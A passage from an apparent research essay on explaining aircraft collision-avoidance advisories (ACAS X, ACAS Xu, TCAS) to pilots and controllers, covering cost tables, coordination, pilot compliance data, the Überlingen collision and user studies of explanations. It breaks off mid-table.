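The extra 0.05 is an online cost, which the system adds to the table's figures during the flight. Engineers use online costs to account for factors that would otherwise require more inputs and a larger table. The best-known online cost keeps aircraft from descending into the ground.

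In Asmar and Kochenderfer's prototype, a descent at 1,500 ft/min has an infinite cost once the own aircraft goes below 1,000 ft, and this remains so until it climbs above 1,200 ft. The gap between the two limits stops the advice from flickering when an aircraft flies close to one of them. It also makes the advice depend on the aircraft's earlier altitude as well as its current one. If the worked encounter took place at 1,150 ft, an aircraft that had come down from above 1,200 ft could still receive "descend", but one that had just taken off would get the option with the next-lowest cost, a climb with a cost of 0.033.

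"Too low to descend" would be an excellent reason code for a pilot. It is short, the pilot can check it against the altimeter, and it answers the question the pilot is likely to ask about the advice.

Other online costs can suppress advisories. The prototype issues no advisory during the first three seconds after it starts tracking an intruder, because its estimates need time to settle. It also adds a cost of 0.05 to a new advisory within ten seconds of the end of the last one. When there is no advisory, the pilot gets no code, but an investigator who asks why the system alerted late would need to know about both rules.

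### Messages from the other aircraft

When the intruder has its own collision-avoidance system, the two systems coordinate so that they do not send both aircraft the same way. A system that selects a climb sends the other aircraft a "do not climb" message. The receiving system then adds a very large penalty to every advisory that would break this instruction. Each aircraft also has a transponder address, a 24-bit number that identifies it. If both systems select the same direction at once, the aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice and the other has to switch.

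Suppose both systems in the worked encounter select a descent in the same second. The advice then depends on the two aircraft's addresses, which are identification numbers unrelated to the encounter. The own aircraft will descend if it has the lower address and climb if it has the higher one.

Coordination has a large effect on safety. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations of two aircraft with ACAS X, collision avoidance without any coordination reduced near collisions to 4.9 per cent of the number without collision avoidance. With all the coordination rules, the figure was 0.3 per cent. Under one rule, even the aircraft with the lower address must cooperate if the other has alerted first. In one encounter, this rule left 340 ft between the aircraft. Without it, the two systems kept reversing their advice and the aircraft passed 15 ft apart.

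The right message is harder to choose for turns. Katz and colleagues explain that two aircraft should turn in the same direction, both left or both right, when they meet head-on, but in opposite directions when one is overtaking the other. ACAS Xu therefore uses a second optimised table only to select the message. Anyone explaining a turn to an investigator might have to explain two table entries on two aircraft.

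The word "coordinated" would be enough for a pilot. From it, the pilot could understand why the system did not choose the more obvious direction, and that the other crew probably has the opposite instruction, so disobeying could bring the aircraft together. A controller could use the same word.

### More than one intruder

ACAS X has no table for encounters with several intruders, because each additional aircraft would add at least three inputs. It looks up the costs for each intruder separately and combines them. For each advisory, it takes the highest cost that any intruder gives, and then it selects the advisory for which this worst cost is lowest. (In terms of rewards, this is the "max-min" rule.)

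Suppose that a second intruder approaches the own aircraft from below in the worked encounter:

| | Descend | Climb | No advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder above | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.080 |
| Intruder below | 0.070 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| Worst cost | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.080 |

The advice changes from a descent to a climb, although nothing about the first intruder has changed. The cost that rules out the descent comes from the intruder below, while the worst cost of the climb comes from the one above. A contrastive explanation that considered only one intruder would be wrong.

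When there are several intruders, the advice also depends on how the designers choose to combine the costs. Asmar and Kochenderfer give an example in which climbing has a cost of 11 for one intruder and 0 for the other, while descending has costs of 7 and 8. Adding the costs favours a climb (11 against 15), but comparing the worst costs favours a descent (8 against 11). They point out that adding would count the penalty for alerting once for every intruder, even though the pilot hears only one alert, and that this might delay the alert. Their prototype also ignores any intruder that would not cause an advisory by itself, so the advice can change suddenly when a second aircraft crosses that threshold.

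An aircraft between two others may be told to level off, which limits its climb or descent to 250 ft/min. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the other aircraft have collision-avoidance systems. In one simulated encounter, the two intruders had none and were only 170 ft apart in altitude, and levelling off between them led to a near collision. If they had carried such systems, a level-off could have worked, because one would have climbed and the other descended. The developers added an online cost to prevent such near collisions.

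Policy plots also become less useful with several intruders, because a plot that varies one intruder's position holds for only one arrangement of the others. Li, Egorov and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied drones that avoid each other by turning. For an encounter of four drones, they fixed two intruders in place and mapped the advice for every position of the third. They then moved one of the fixed intruders by 150 m and drew the maps again.

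A pilot could use a code naming the aircraft that ruled out the expected manoeuvre, such as "traffic below". An engineer would want the whole table of costs, with one row for each intruder.

### Assumptions about pilots and intruders

The table also depends on how quickly its designers expected pilots to respond. In the worked encounter, a descent at 1,500 ft/min leaves 425 ft with a five-second delay and 375 ft with a seven-second delay. If the simplified TCAS rule requires 400 ft, assuming the longer delay would lead it to advise a descent at 2,500 ft/min.

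Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer computed an optimised table of advice for each of two models of the pilot. In both models, a pilot who has not yet responded to a first advisory has a one-in-six chance of doing so each second, which gives an average delay of five seconds. When the advice changes, a pilot who has not yet taken up the new advisory follows none in the first model, but usually continues with the old one in the second. They plotted the advice for two level aircraft when the pilot was already following a descend advisory. The second table gave a reversal in more situations, because a pilot who is still descending needs more time to turn the manoeuvre around. It also gave a steeper descent in some situations where the first table did not. The advice differed in these situations even though every input in the explanation was the same.

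The system's advice assumes that pilots will respond within about five seconds. Pilots cannot use this explanation during an encounter, but it is worth teaching in training because a slower response can raise the risk of a near collision. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's simulations, that risk rose by about 130 per cent with ACAS X and 35 per cent with TCAS when one pilot took two seconds longer than usual to respond to each advisory, although ACAS X remained the safer of the two.

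The assumptions about intruders are equally hard to see. Intruders in the model behind the table have no flight plans. If a controller has told the intruder in the worked encounter to level off now, a descent is much safer than a climb, but the table's advice still reflects every possible path, weighted by how common it is in the model.

Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, found signs that this matters to operators. Nine professional remote pilots watched videos of ACAS Xu guidance for staying well clear of other traffic, which marks the headings to avoid and comes before any resolution advisory. They mostly said it was clear how the system had arrived at its guidance, but much less clear how the guidance would take the drone safely past the intruder. In one encounter, the drone turned away and back several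 times and ended up roughly parallel to the intruder. Several pilots would have turned the other way at the start and passed behind the intruder.

Part of this behaviour came from the simulated pilot, who always turned to the nearest permitted heading and then back towards the original course. But Stroeve and colleagues also point out that current standards for such systems use positions and speeds, not planned routes. Eight of the nine pilots preferred a rival system that used both aircraft's routes and displayed a complete path, and the ninth had no preference. A reason code cannot supply a planned route that the system does not have. At most, it could remind a controller or remote pilot, who may know the route, that the advice does not take it into account.

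### Fifteen months of adjusting the costs

The last hidden influence is the set of penalties the designers chose. Holland and colleagues describe how a team adjusted them in nine rounds over fifteen months. In each round, the team computed a new table, simulated it on large sets of encounters, compared the results with those of TCAS, and changed the penalties to correct whatever it disliked.

The first version reduced collision risk but behaved in ways that pilots would not have accepted. It issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS, including ten within 21 seconds in a single encounter. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The first version also issued advisories to cross the intruder's altitude 54 per cent more often than TCAS did, but by the last round the system issued them 53 per cent less often. Early versions gave too many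 climb and descend advisories, so the team added a penalty that grows with the difference between the advised vertical rate and the current one.

These decisions can determine the answer to a pilot's question. If a pilot asks why ACAS X first advised levelling off and only later a climb, the answer is that the team preferred to begin with the gentlest advisory that seemed safe and strengthen it if necessary. TCAS tends to begin with a stronger advisory and weaken it later. In the replayed encounters, TCAS weakened a climb or descent to a level-off more than 9,200 times, compared with 14 times for ACAS X.

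Changing one penalty can also determine whether a system issues an advisory at all. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's 2011 prototype used a penalty of 0.01 for an alert, while Asmar and Kochenderfer's 2013 prototype used 0.0025. Both used a penalty of 1 for a near collision. Suppose that an advisory would reduce the chance of a near collision from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent. Considering only these two penalties, the expected penalty without an alert is 0.015 for both prototypes. With an alert, it is 0.019 for the older prototype and 0.0115 for the newer one, so only the newer one would alert.

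Some penalties reflect local procedures. In Asmar and Kochenderfer's prototype, an advisory that requires a manoeuvre carries an extra penalty of 0.01 if the intruder is more than 500 ft away in altitude. Holland and colleagues report that 51 per cent of TCAS advisories in busy American airspace occurred when aircraft were passing 500 ft apart by visual rules, a procedure they say is rare elsewhere, and that reducing these advisories was one of their aims. A pilot told only that "the intruder is 510 ft above" would therefore need to know why the designers cared about 500 ft to understand why the system gave no advisory.

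The phrase "penalty for crossing" would not help a pilot in the cockpit, but certifiers and investigators need a history of the penalties, with the reason for each change. Without that history, the penalties could become as hard to justify as some of the old TCAS rules.

### When the main reason is enough

A pilot with seconds to act needs only the dominant reason for the advice when the minor influences, such as transponder addresses and penalties from 2013, could be removed without changing the advice. Software could test this by recalculating the advice from the most likely situation alone, with one intruder, no earlier advisory, no messages and no online costs. If the advice stayed the same, tau, altitude and vertical rates would be enough for the pilot. This probably covers most encounters, since most involve a single intruder and many are far from the boundary between a climb and a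 descent.

The main reason for an advisory may explain its direction better than its timing. In one of Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer's simulations, the prototype advised a descent, which had a cost of 0.044, compared with 0.055 for a climb and 0.046 for no advisory. Descending was clearly better than climbing, but only slightly better than waiting. The difference was small because the cost of waiting assumes that the system can still alert a second later. Waiting longer would have been dangerous. In the same encounter, TCAS alerted six seconds later than the prototype, and the result was a near collision.

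The reply fails when the dominant reason is an argument against the advice, as in the example with a 60 per cent chance that the intruder is 250 ft above. A pilot who hears "the intruder is above" then has a reason to disobey. TCAS already handles one case of this kind by adding the word "crossing" to the spoken instruction when the pilot must cross the intruder's altitude. Holland and colleagues explain that pilots may otherwise think an advisory to move towards the threat is a mistake. With the added word, pilots know what to expect, though not the underlying reason. Codes such as "too low to descend", "coordinated" and "traffic below" could work in the same way, and the system would need to use them only when the advice contradicted what the pilot could see.

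## How pilots respond to advisories that come without reasons

The argument for giving pilots reasons for advisories has three premises: pilots often fail to follow advisories, they do so because they do not understand the advisories, and an explanation would reach them in time to change what they do. TCAS has issued instructions without reasons since the 1990s, so there is evidence on each premise.

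### How often pilots follow advisories

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) analysed a year of radar recordings for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. They could score 1,032 initial advisories that lasted at least eight seconds.

They used two methods. The strict one compares the aircraft's vertical rate with the required rate a fixed time after the advisory. The lenient one, which they added after the first edition of the report, gives credit to a pilot who is changing the vertical rate as quickly as TCAS expects, even if the aircraft has not reached the required rate yet. These are the results in per cent:

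| Response | Strict, 8 s | Strict, 12 s | Lenient, 8 s | Lenient, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38 | 55 | 55 | 54 |
| Too weak | 24 | 17 | 31 | 28 |
| No response | not separate | not separate | 9 | 6 |
| Opposite | 34 | 17 | 1 | 1 |
| Excessive | 5 | 11 | 4 | 11 |

The finding that pilots flew a third of advisories the opposite way results mostly from the strict method. About two thirds of the advisories were instructions to level off, typically issued when the aircraft was climbing or descending at more than 2,100 ft/min. A pilot climbing at that rate who responds exactly as TCAS assumes is still climbing at about 650 ft/min after eight seconds. Michalski and Drozdowski found that most of the "opposite" responses to level-off advisories were late responses of this kind. The lenient method counts a response as opposite only if the vertical rate changed in the wrong direction.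 Of 759 responses to level-off advisories, the strict method counted 315 as opposite and the lenient method counted one.

The improvement at 12 seconds has the same cause. Under the strict method, the share of level-offs that pilots followed rose from 43 to 63 per cent with the extra four seconds, while the share for climbs and descents rose only from 24 to 26 per cent. Climbs and descents are the main problem, because compliance with them was low under the lenient method too. At eight seconds, that method counted 31 per cent as followed and 39 per cent as too weak, and detected no response to 23 per cent.

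American data show a similar pattern. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, examined 80,955 encounters that began with a climb or descend advisory. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft reached 400 ft/min in the right direction within 15 seconds, although these advisories require 1,500 ft/min. Even so, pilots complied in only 56 per cent of encounters, and in 29 per cent of those where following the advisory meant reversing an existing climb or descent.

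Pilots report far fewer failures to follow advisories. Of the 3,800 pilots who answered an online survey for EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA not Followed* (2017), 1,387 had received an advisory in the previous five years. Their answers imply that pilots did not follow, or did not precisely follow, about 11 per cent of advisories. The survey was voluntary and relied on memory, and pilots may not have noticed when they responded too slowly or too weakly. Radar data are better evidence of how often pilots comply, but they cannot show what a pilot was thinking.

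### What pilots give as their reasons

The same survey asked pilots why they had not followed an advisory. It received 131 answers:

| Reason | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the traffic, avoided it by eye, or both | 59 | 45% |
| Advisory ended before the pilot could respond | 20 | 15% |
| Too close to the ground | 14 | 11% |
| Did not trust the system | 6 | 5% |
| Parallel or closely spaced runways | 6 | 5% |
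| Contradictory instruction from a controller | 5 | 4% |
| Heard the other pilot reacting | 4 | 3% |
| Training had not covered this type of advisory | 2 | 2% |
| Misread the display | 0 | 0% |
| Other | 15 | 11% |

Only eight of these answers, about 6 per cent, clearly concern understanding or trust. Most of the pilots thought they knew something that made the advisory unnecessary or unsafe. EUROCONTROL estimates that about 38 per cent of the failures may have been legitimate, for instance because the aircraft was near the ground or the advisory was too brief.

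EUROCONTROL does not list seeing the traffic as a legitimate reason for not following an advisory. International rules require pilots to follow an advisory even if they have an aircraft in sight, unless doing so would endanger their own aircraft. Pilots are unlikely to be able to confirm that the aircraft they see is the one that triggered the advisory, or to judge its path. American rules, however, let pilots decline an advisory if they have definitely identified the intruder and can keep safely clear of it.

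The survey probably understates misunderstanding, because people who misread a situation often don't know they did. EUROCONTROL describes an incident in which the pilot of a regional jet on approach had an ultralight in sight and received an advisory to climb. The pilot judged that the ultralight was already higher and descended to pass beneath it, but it was actually 200 ft lower. The advisory reversed, and the two aircraft passed 200 ft apart vertically and about 0.07 nautical miles horizontally.

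A code such as "traffic below" would have contradicted the pilot's mistaken belief. But a TCAS traffic display normally shows the intruder's relative altitude beside its symbol, so this information was probably already in the cockpit, and the pilot trusted the view through the window instead.

Pilots often used to misunderstand the instruction itself. In the version of TCAS before 7.1, up to two thirds of advisories were "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which required the pilot to climb or descend more slowly. EUROCONTROL found many cases in which pilots increased their vertical rate instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off", which made the required action clearer but still gave no reason for it.

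### When ignoring an advisory is not a mistake

Many advisories concern aircraft that are in no danger. About half of those in busy American airspace involve aircraft routinely passing 500 ft apart, and 12 per cent come during approaches to parallel runways, according to Londner and Moss. An aircraft approaching the neighbouring runway may be close enough to trigger an instruction to climb, and a pilot who followed it would have to abandon the landing. Only 7 per cent of pilots complied when such an instruction required them to reverse a descent. Londner and Moss therefore caution that failing to comply does not necessarily make a flight less safe.

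Level-off advisories typically arise when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned altitude and another aircraft is 1,000 ft beyond it. TCAS projects the climb or descent past that altitude and predicts a conflict. The crew knows that the aircraft is about to level off anyway, and Michalski and Drozdowski mention a common view that pilots often wait until they reach the assigned altitude before complying.

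An accurate explanation could reduce compliance in these cases. If the display showed "closing fast on traffic 1,000 ft above your assigned level", a pilot who intended to stop at that level would have a good reason to disregard the advisory. The pilot would usually be right, but TCAS exists for the encounters in which the pilot is wrong, such as when the pilot has set the wrong altitude.

Pilots do not reliably pick out these exceptions. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters and varied each pilot's probability of responding with the encounter. The estimated collision risk was higher than with the average probability throughout, because pilots were less likely to respond in the riskiest encounters. The probabilities came from recordings of mostly safe traffic, so the result assumes that pilots would behave the same way in real danger. Still, it is a reason not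 to treat every ignored advisory as good judgement.

The few close encounters in the European radar data also suggest that compliance matters. The vertical gap when passing the intruder averaged 407 ft for four aircraft whose pilots followed a descend advisory, 295 ft for 12 whose pilots responded too weakly, and 60 ft for two whose pilots flew the opposite way.

### Überlingen and the controller's instruction

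Few of the survey's answers involved contradictory instructions from controllers, but these can be deadly. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were approaching each other at the same altitude near Überlingen. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the same crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to descend, the 757's crew followed their advisory, and the aircraft collided. All 71 people on both aircraft died.

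The Tupolev's crew had two opposite instructions and no reason for either. It would have helped them most to know that TCAS coordinates its advisories, so an instruction to climb meant that the other crew was probably being told to descend. The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, so could not have told them this. But TCAS coordinates advisories in every encounter between two aircraft with working systems, so pilots can learn this well in advance.

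In June 2011, nine years after the collision, the crew of a Raytheon 390 business jet over Switzerland also followed a controller's instruction instead of the TCAS advisory, although the advisory takes priority. They had begun to climb as TCAS instructed when a controller told them to descend. They descended, although the climb advisory stayed on for another 23 seconds, and passed an Airbus A319 at a distance of 50 ft vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, which summarises this and similar incidents, both pilots held management positions at their airline, and the investigation could not explain why they broke its procedures.

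The crew were senior enough that they probably knew the rule. A controller's urgent voice may be hard to disobey, particularly for pilots who have obeyed controllers throughout their careers. If so, practice at disobeying controllers would help more than adding information to the display.

### Whether a reason could arrive in time

TCAS allows pilots five seconds to respond to a first advisory and two and a half seconds for any later one. An advisory may not last much longer than the time allowed for a response. In the European data, 38 per cent of the climb advisories still active after eight seconds had ended by 12 seconds.

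*Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories* (Pritchett and Fleming, 2013) reports experiments that tested several ways of improving pilots' responses. Airline pilots flew a simulator with a full version of TCAS in a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas-Fort Worth, while an air traffic controller directed them. The researchers urged the pilots to use their best judgement in resolving conflicts, so they were free to disagree with TCAS.

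The pilots complied fully in 68 per cent of runs. On average, they were in compliance for 96.6 per cent of the time that an advisory was active, which implies about 89 per cent in the runs where they did not comply fully. Most lapses were therefore partial. Pritchett and Fleming then compared three remedies:

- Changes to the traffic display had no significant effect.
- A training programme was effective.
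- Automatic execution increased full compliance overall, but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs.

The display experiment is the closest thing here to a test of explanations in the cockpit. A traffic display can help pilots understand an advisory, and *Improving Pilot Understanding of TCAS Through the Traffic Situation Display* (Cleveland, 2013), a thesis that Pritchett supervised, set out to redesign it for that purpose. But the display shows the traffic without stating why one manoeuvre is better than another. The display experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that more information about the traffic is enough, but it leaves open whether a stated reason would work.

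A stated reason would have to be a word or two long, like the "crossing" that TCAS already adds to some instructions. Pilots may still not comply, as happened in one of EUROCONTROL's incidents. A Boeing 777 was descending towards 4,000 ft when a small jet climbed towards it from below. The crew received "Descend, crossing descend" but did not comply because, the captain later explained, descending seemed likely to bring the aircraft closer together. TCAS strengthened the advisory, but the crew disregarded that too, and the aircraft passed 100 to 200 ft apart vertically and half a nautical mile horizontally.

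EUROCONTROL attributes the captain's decision to a lack of TCAS training. TCAS announced the word "crossing" in time, but it meant little to a captain who had not learned why passing through the intruder's altitude can be safer. In the survey, only about 30 per cent of pilots reported training on crossing advisories.

### Letting the aircraft fly the advisory

Airbus has instead developed a function that lets the autopilot fly the manoeuvre, so when the autopilot is on, the pilot does not have to understand the advisory or even react to it. If the autopilot is off, the pilot can follow guidance on the main flight display. The autopilot starts without delay and aims for the required climb or descent rate plus 200 ft/min, so that the crew can easily see that it is responding. For a level-off, it aims for zero. In 2017, the function was available on all Airbus types except the A340, and EUROCONTROL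 thought that patents made it unlikely to spread to other manufacturers.

Airbus presents this function alongside another that prevents some unnecessary level-off advisories. When a traffic alert sounds as the aircraft nears its selected altitude, the second function reduces the climb or descent rate early, so that TCAS no longer predicts a conflict.

EUROCONTROL rated automatic following of advisories far above the other safeguards. It listed 22 ways a response can go wrong, from not noticing the advisory to moving the controls incorrectly, and used expert judgement to score how well each safeguard would work against them. Automatic following scored 49 points, compared with 12 for training pilots to obey advisories and enforcing the rule, and 4 for training on a wider range of encounters. These scores weight rare and common failures equally. EUROCONTROL acknowledges that training could still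 be effective, because so many failures have the same cause, which is that the pilot has seen the traffic.

Pilots can also override an automated manoeuvre. Crossing climbs may have had a poor result in the simulator because pilots took over when the aircraft began to climb towards the intruder, although the published summary gives no cause. If so, those pilots needed a reason not to intervene. Because the aircraft would already be manoeuvring, they would have slightly longer to take in a word such as "crossing" or "coordinated" than pilots who have to start the manoeuvre by hand.

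### Teaching the reasons beforehand

The first of the three premises holds for climbs and descents, where pilots often respond weakly or not at all. The second is true of a minority of failures, though these include some of the most dangerous. The third is false for any explanation longer than a word or two. The premises therefore make a poor case for explaining each advisory in the cockpit, but a better one for explaining advisories in training.

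Pilots will not learn these reasons from experience alone. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, calculated from the first edition of the radar study that an advisory occurs about once in 6,500 flight hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every eight years, and might never receive a crossing advisory.

The form of the training seems to matter. *Training pilots for collision avoidance* describes a programme that used a combined cockpit and air traffic control simulator to give pilots conflicting information from TCAS and the controller, as happened at Überlingen. Afterwards, pilots complied with TCAS more often when the two conflicted. The finding supports realistic practice, but it does not show whether pilots had learned why TCAS deserves priority or had simply become used to giving it priority.

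Simulating advisories without warning may also help pilots follow real ones. In EUROCONTROL's survey, 59 per cent of the pilots who had failed to follow an advisory said that instructors warned them before a simulated one, compared with 46 per cent of those who had followed theirs. This is only a correlation, and airlines that give warnings may differ in other ways.

In IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, the international federations of pilots and controllers also recommend recurrent training on how TCAS works, how to respond to it and what its limits are. They tell pilots not to assume that the aircraft they see outside is the one on the display, and to leave the autopilot connected if it can fly the advisory. They also recommend reducing vertical speed to 1,500 ft/min or less in the last 1,000 ft before levelling off. A pilot who knows that TCAS projects the current climb rate forwards can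 see why this helps, and may avoid the advisory altogether by doing it.

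## What happens when operators are given explanations

Researchers have shown explanations to air traffic controllers and ships' officers, and have compared ways of presenting advice to remote pilots. Whether an explanation "works" depends on the outcome they measure, and four outcomes are easy to confuse:

| Outcome | Meaning | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | The operator wants the explanation or rates it highly | Ratings and stated preferences |
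| Understanding | The operator knows what the system does and why | Correct predictions of its advice in new encounters |
| Acceptance | The operator follows the advice | The share of advisories followed |
| Better decisions | The operator follows right advice and rejects wrong advice | Decisions scored against a known right answer |

An explanation that achieves one outcome may not achieve another. In the worked encounter, a pilot might like the reason "because the intruder is above" and descend at once, but wrongly conclude that the system always advises descending when an intruder is above.

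### Whether controllers want explanations

For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (2025), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries for two to three and a half hours each. The controllers imagined a busy sector in which an AI system proposes turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of another. For each of 11 goals, they said whether they would accept the advice and whether they would need an explanation.

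All eight wanted explanations for writing reports, and seven wanted them for justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted them for learning from the system, and six for finding out why it had given different advice on two similar conflicts. Only one wanted an explanation for advice they already agreed with, and only on request. Five saw no need for explanations if they distrusted the system, and one controller pointed out that someone who distrusts the system will probably distrust its explanations too.

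Of the 11 goals, the controllers ranked checking that the advice was safe as the most important, and reports and talking to supervisors as the least important, though with eight people the differences were not statistically significant. Some hoped that the system would word a report "in a way that protects me". An explanation written for that purpose could make a poor decision look better than it was.

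The interviews measured what controllers say they need, which is closest to liking. Hurter, Degas and colleagues, in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, showed actual explanations to 11 experts, most of them instructors, and 10 students who were about to finish their training. An algorithm resolved conflicts by changing the routes of aircraft, and participants saw its solutions in three forms:

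- The "black box" showed only the solution and the instructions to give.
- The heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely fly and red areas where their paths would conflict.
- The storyboard showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what to do if the controller acted late.

For each conflict, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds and studied the solution for up to a minute. They then drew the solution they would use and answered questions.

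Participants found the black box more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033) or the storyboard (p < 0.001), and easier to understand than the storyboard (p = 0.030). Hurter and colleagues give no effect sizes. The explanations also did not make participants feel they better understood why the system had generated its solution. On a scale of 1 to 5, the published average ratings of this understanding were 4.33, 4.33 and 4.22 in easy conflicts, and 3.44 for all three displays in hard ones.

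All 11 experts preferred the black box, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the students preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one the storyboard. Experts may have favoured the black box partly because it resembled the tools they already used. In brain recordings, the experts seemed to react more positively to the storyboard, but the difference was not significant.

Hurter and colleagues advise against giving explanations when controllers are under time pressure, and suggest using them in training and debriefing instead. This agrees with EASA's guidance, but their evidence consists of ratings and interviews. Participants drew a solution after every conflict, but the published results do not compare the quality of these drawings between displays. That comparison could have shown whether any display improved decisions. It would have been particularly useful for the students,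 some of whom said they doubted their own solution when the algorithm proposed a different one.

### What remote pilots prefer and how they perform

Nearly all of the nine remote pilots in the study by Stroeve and colleagues preferred complete routes to ACAS Xu guidance, and as a group they rated the route system much higher for competence and trust. Every pilot who rated the two systems differently for competence rated the route system higher, so the rank-biserial correlation, an effect size that runs from −1 to 1, was at its extreme. For trust, it was 0.79 in the same direction. The pilots also agreed more with the turns that the simulated pilot made under route guidance. In three of the four pairs of videos, the average difference in agreement was 1.2 to 1.6 times its standard deviation, where anything above 0.8 counts as large.

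After each video, the pilots also had to pick which of six drawings correctly showed the paths of both aircraft. They were right 28 times out of 36 with ACAS Xu and 29 times with the route system. So although their ratings of the two systems differed greatly, they did almost equally well on the only question that had a right answer. However, the question tested whether pilots could recognise what they had just watched, which is easier than predicting what the system would advise next.

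The study cannot show how much of the preference was for a clearer explanation, because the systems also gave different advice. The ratings also depended on the order of the videos. Pilots who saw ACAS Xu first considered it less risky than those who saw it after the route system did, but these groups had only five and four members.

The pilots in that study watched videos. In a NASA experiment, 16 active-duty drone pilots instead flew a simulated aircraft with an early version of ACAS Xu. *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, by Smith, Rorie and colleagues, describes the experiment, which compared two layouts of the same information. One put traffic and advice on the pilot's main map, and the other put them on a separate screen. Neither layout gave reasons for the advice, so the experiment tested only how the information was presented.

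Most of the pilots (88 per cent) preferred the combined layout. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated its traffic information as easier to understand (4.87 against 4.20) and said it helped them more in keeping clear of other aircraft (4.80 against 3.33). The published statistics imply standardised differences of about 0.6 (medium) and 0.95 (large).

But Monk, Keeler and colleagues (2020), in *ACAS-Xu Run 5 HITL (June 2019)*, found that the layout had no effect on the same pilots' performance, although the pilots preferred it and believed it helped them.

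Pilots also rated the ACAS Xu alerts and guidance as clear (4.15 out of 5) and effective (4.54) despite a serious fault in the display. In the scripted encounters that began with an early alert, pilots lost the required separation nine times from an intruder that was broadcasting its position. In six of the nine, the display had shown a climb or descent as safe when it was not. ACAS Xu gave its guidance as vertical speeds, and the control station converted these into altitudes. A large change of altitude could therefore look safe when the guidance called for a faster climb or descent.

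Automatically filling in the advised heading or altitude seems to have helped pilots more than the layout did. The control station entered the value, so a pilot only had to click "Send". Pilots responded to the first advisory in 2.9 seconds on average, and within the required five seconds 97 per cent of the time. In an earlier test without this feature, they took more than seven seconds to respond to the first horizontal advisories, although other differences between the tests may have contributed.

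Rorie, Smith and colleagues (2020) report in *A human-in-the-loop evaluation of ACAS Xu* that compliance fell substantially when the system changed the target heading during a turn. According to Monk and colleagues, pilots followed 88 to 98 per cent of first horizontal advisories but only 51 per cent of later ones. The pilots said they were already turning in the right direction and considered the updates excessive. They needed fewer updates rather than a reason for each one, and a later version of ACAS Xu gave fewer.

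### Advice in a controller's own style

Controllers might need fewer explanations if the system solved conflicts as they would. In *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, Westin, Borst and colleagues tested this with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32. Each controller first solved 36 conflicts without help. Four to six weeks later, they received advice in three styles: one based on their own solutions, one based on the group's, and one that a computer had optimised without regard to either.

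The advice also came with three levels of explanation. The lowest was a line showing the advised heading. The next added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest added text that included the target separation. Every controller experienced all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios.

Westin and colleagues recorded whether controllers accepted or altered the advice, how much they agreed with it, how well they thought they understood it, and their workload and response time. These measures do not show whether explanations help controllers catch mistakes in the advice, because no condition was designed to give wrong advice.

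The level of explanation had no significant main effect on any measure, but the style of the advice affected agreement in three of the four combinations of country and scenario. The published statistics imply effect sizes (partial eta squared) of 0.34, 0.53 and 0.61 for these three. By convention, 0.14 is a large effect.

Controllers did not always agree most with advice that matched their own style. In one Italian scenario, controllers agreed most with the optimised advice, while in one Swedish scenario they agreed least with it. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, aiming for a separation of about 7 nautical miles in Italy and 10.5 in Sweden. The "personal" advice was unreliable because it was based on six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. The study therefore gives only weak support for personalised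 advice.

The study by Westin and colleagues gives a better reason to doubt that explanations should increase acceptance. The researchers divided the controllers by how close their usual separation was to the target of the optimised advice. In one Italian scenario with the full explanation, the closer half typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half changed it by a median of 2.57 nautical miles. With less explanation, the pattern was similar but not significant. Once the text stated the target, controllers who preferred a different separation could see that the advice did not suit them, and this better understanding may be why they accepted it less.

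### Editing a choice to teach the system

*Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support* (Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people explained their choices to a computer. They used Cognitive Shadow, a prototype that learns how a person makes decisions and alerts them when a new decision doesn't fit the pattern. Such an alert could catch a mistake caused by tiredness or distraction.

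The participants were 44 students and employees of Université Laval in Canada, not pilots. In each case, a storm lay ahead of their simulated aircraft, and they could stay on course, divert to one of two points off to the side, or fly over the storm. They had to avoid the most intense part of the storm and stay within the available fuel. Within those limits, they decided how to weigh fuel against distance from the storm.

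The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants chose the best option in 130 cases.
2. In 20 more cases, they chose the best and second-best options, then changed one factor so that they would prefer the second. For example, someone who preferred a sideways diversion might reduce the fuel needed to fly over the storm until that became the better choice.
3. In 20 new cases, the system recommended a different option whenever a participant's choice did not match its prediction. The participant could then switch or refuse.

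The edits in the second phase are "inverse" counterfactuals because a person supplies them instead of a computer. Ramon Alaman and colleagues expected them to show the system where each person's preference changes from one option to another. All participants made the edits, but the system learned from them for only half. For the other half, it learned from their original choices in those 20 cases, so it had 150 cases in both groups.

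| | Learned from original choices | Learned from edits | p | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
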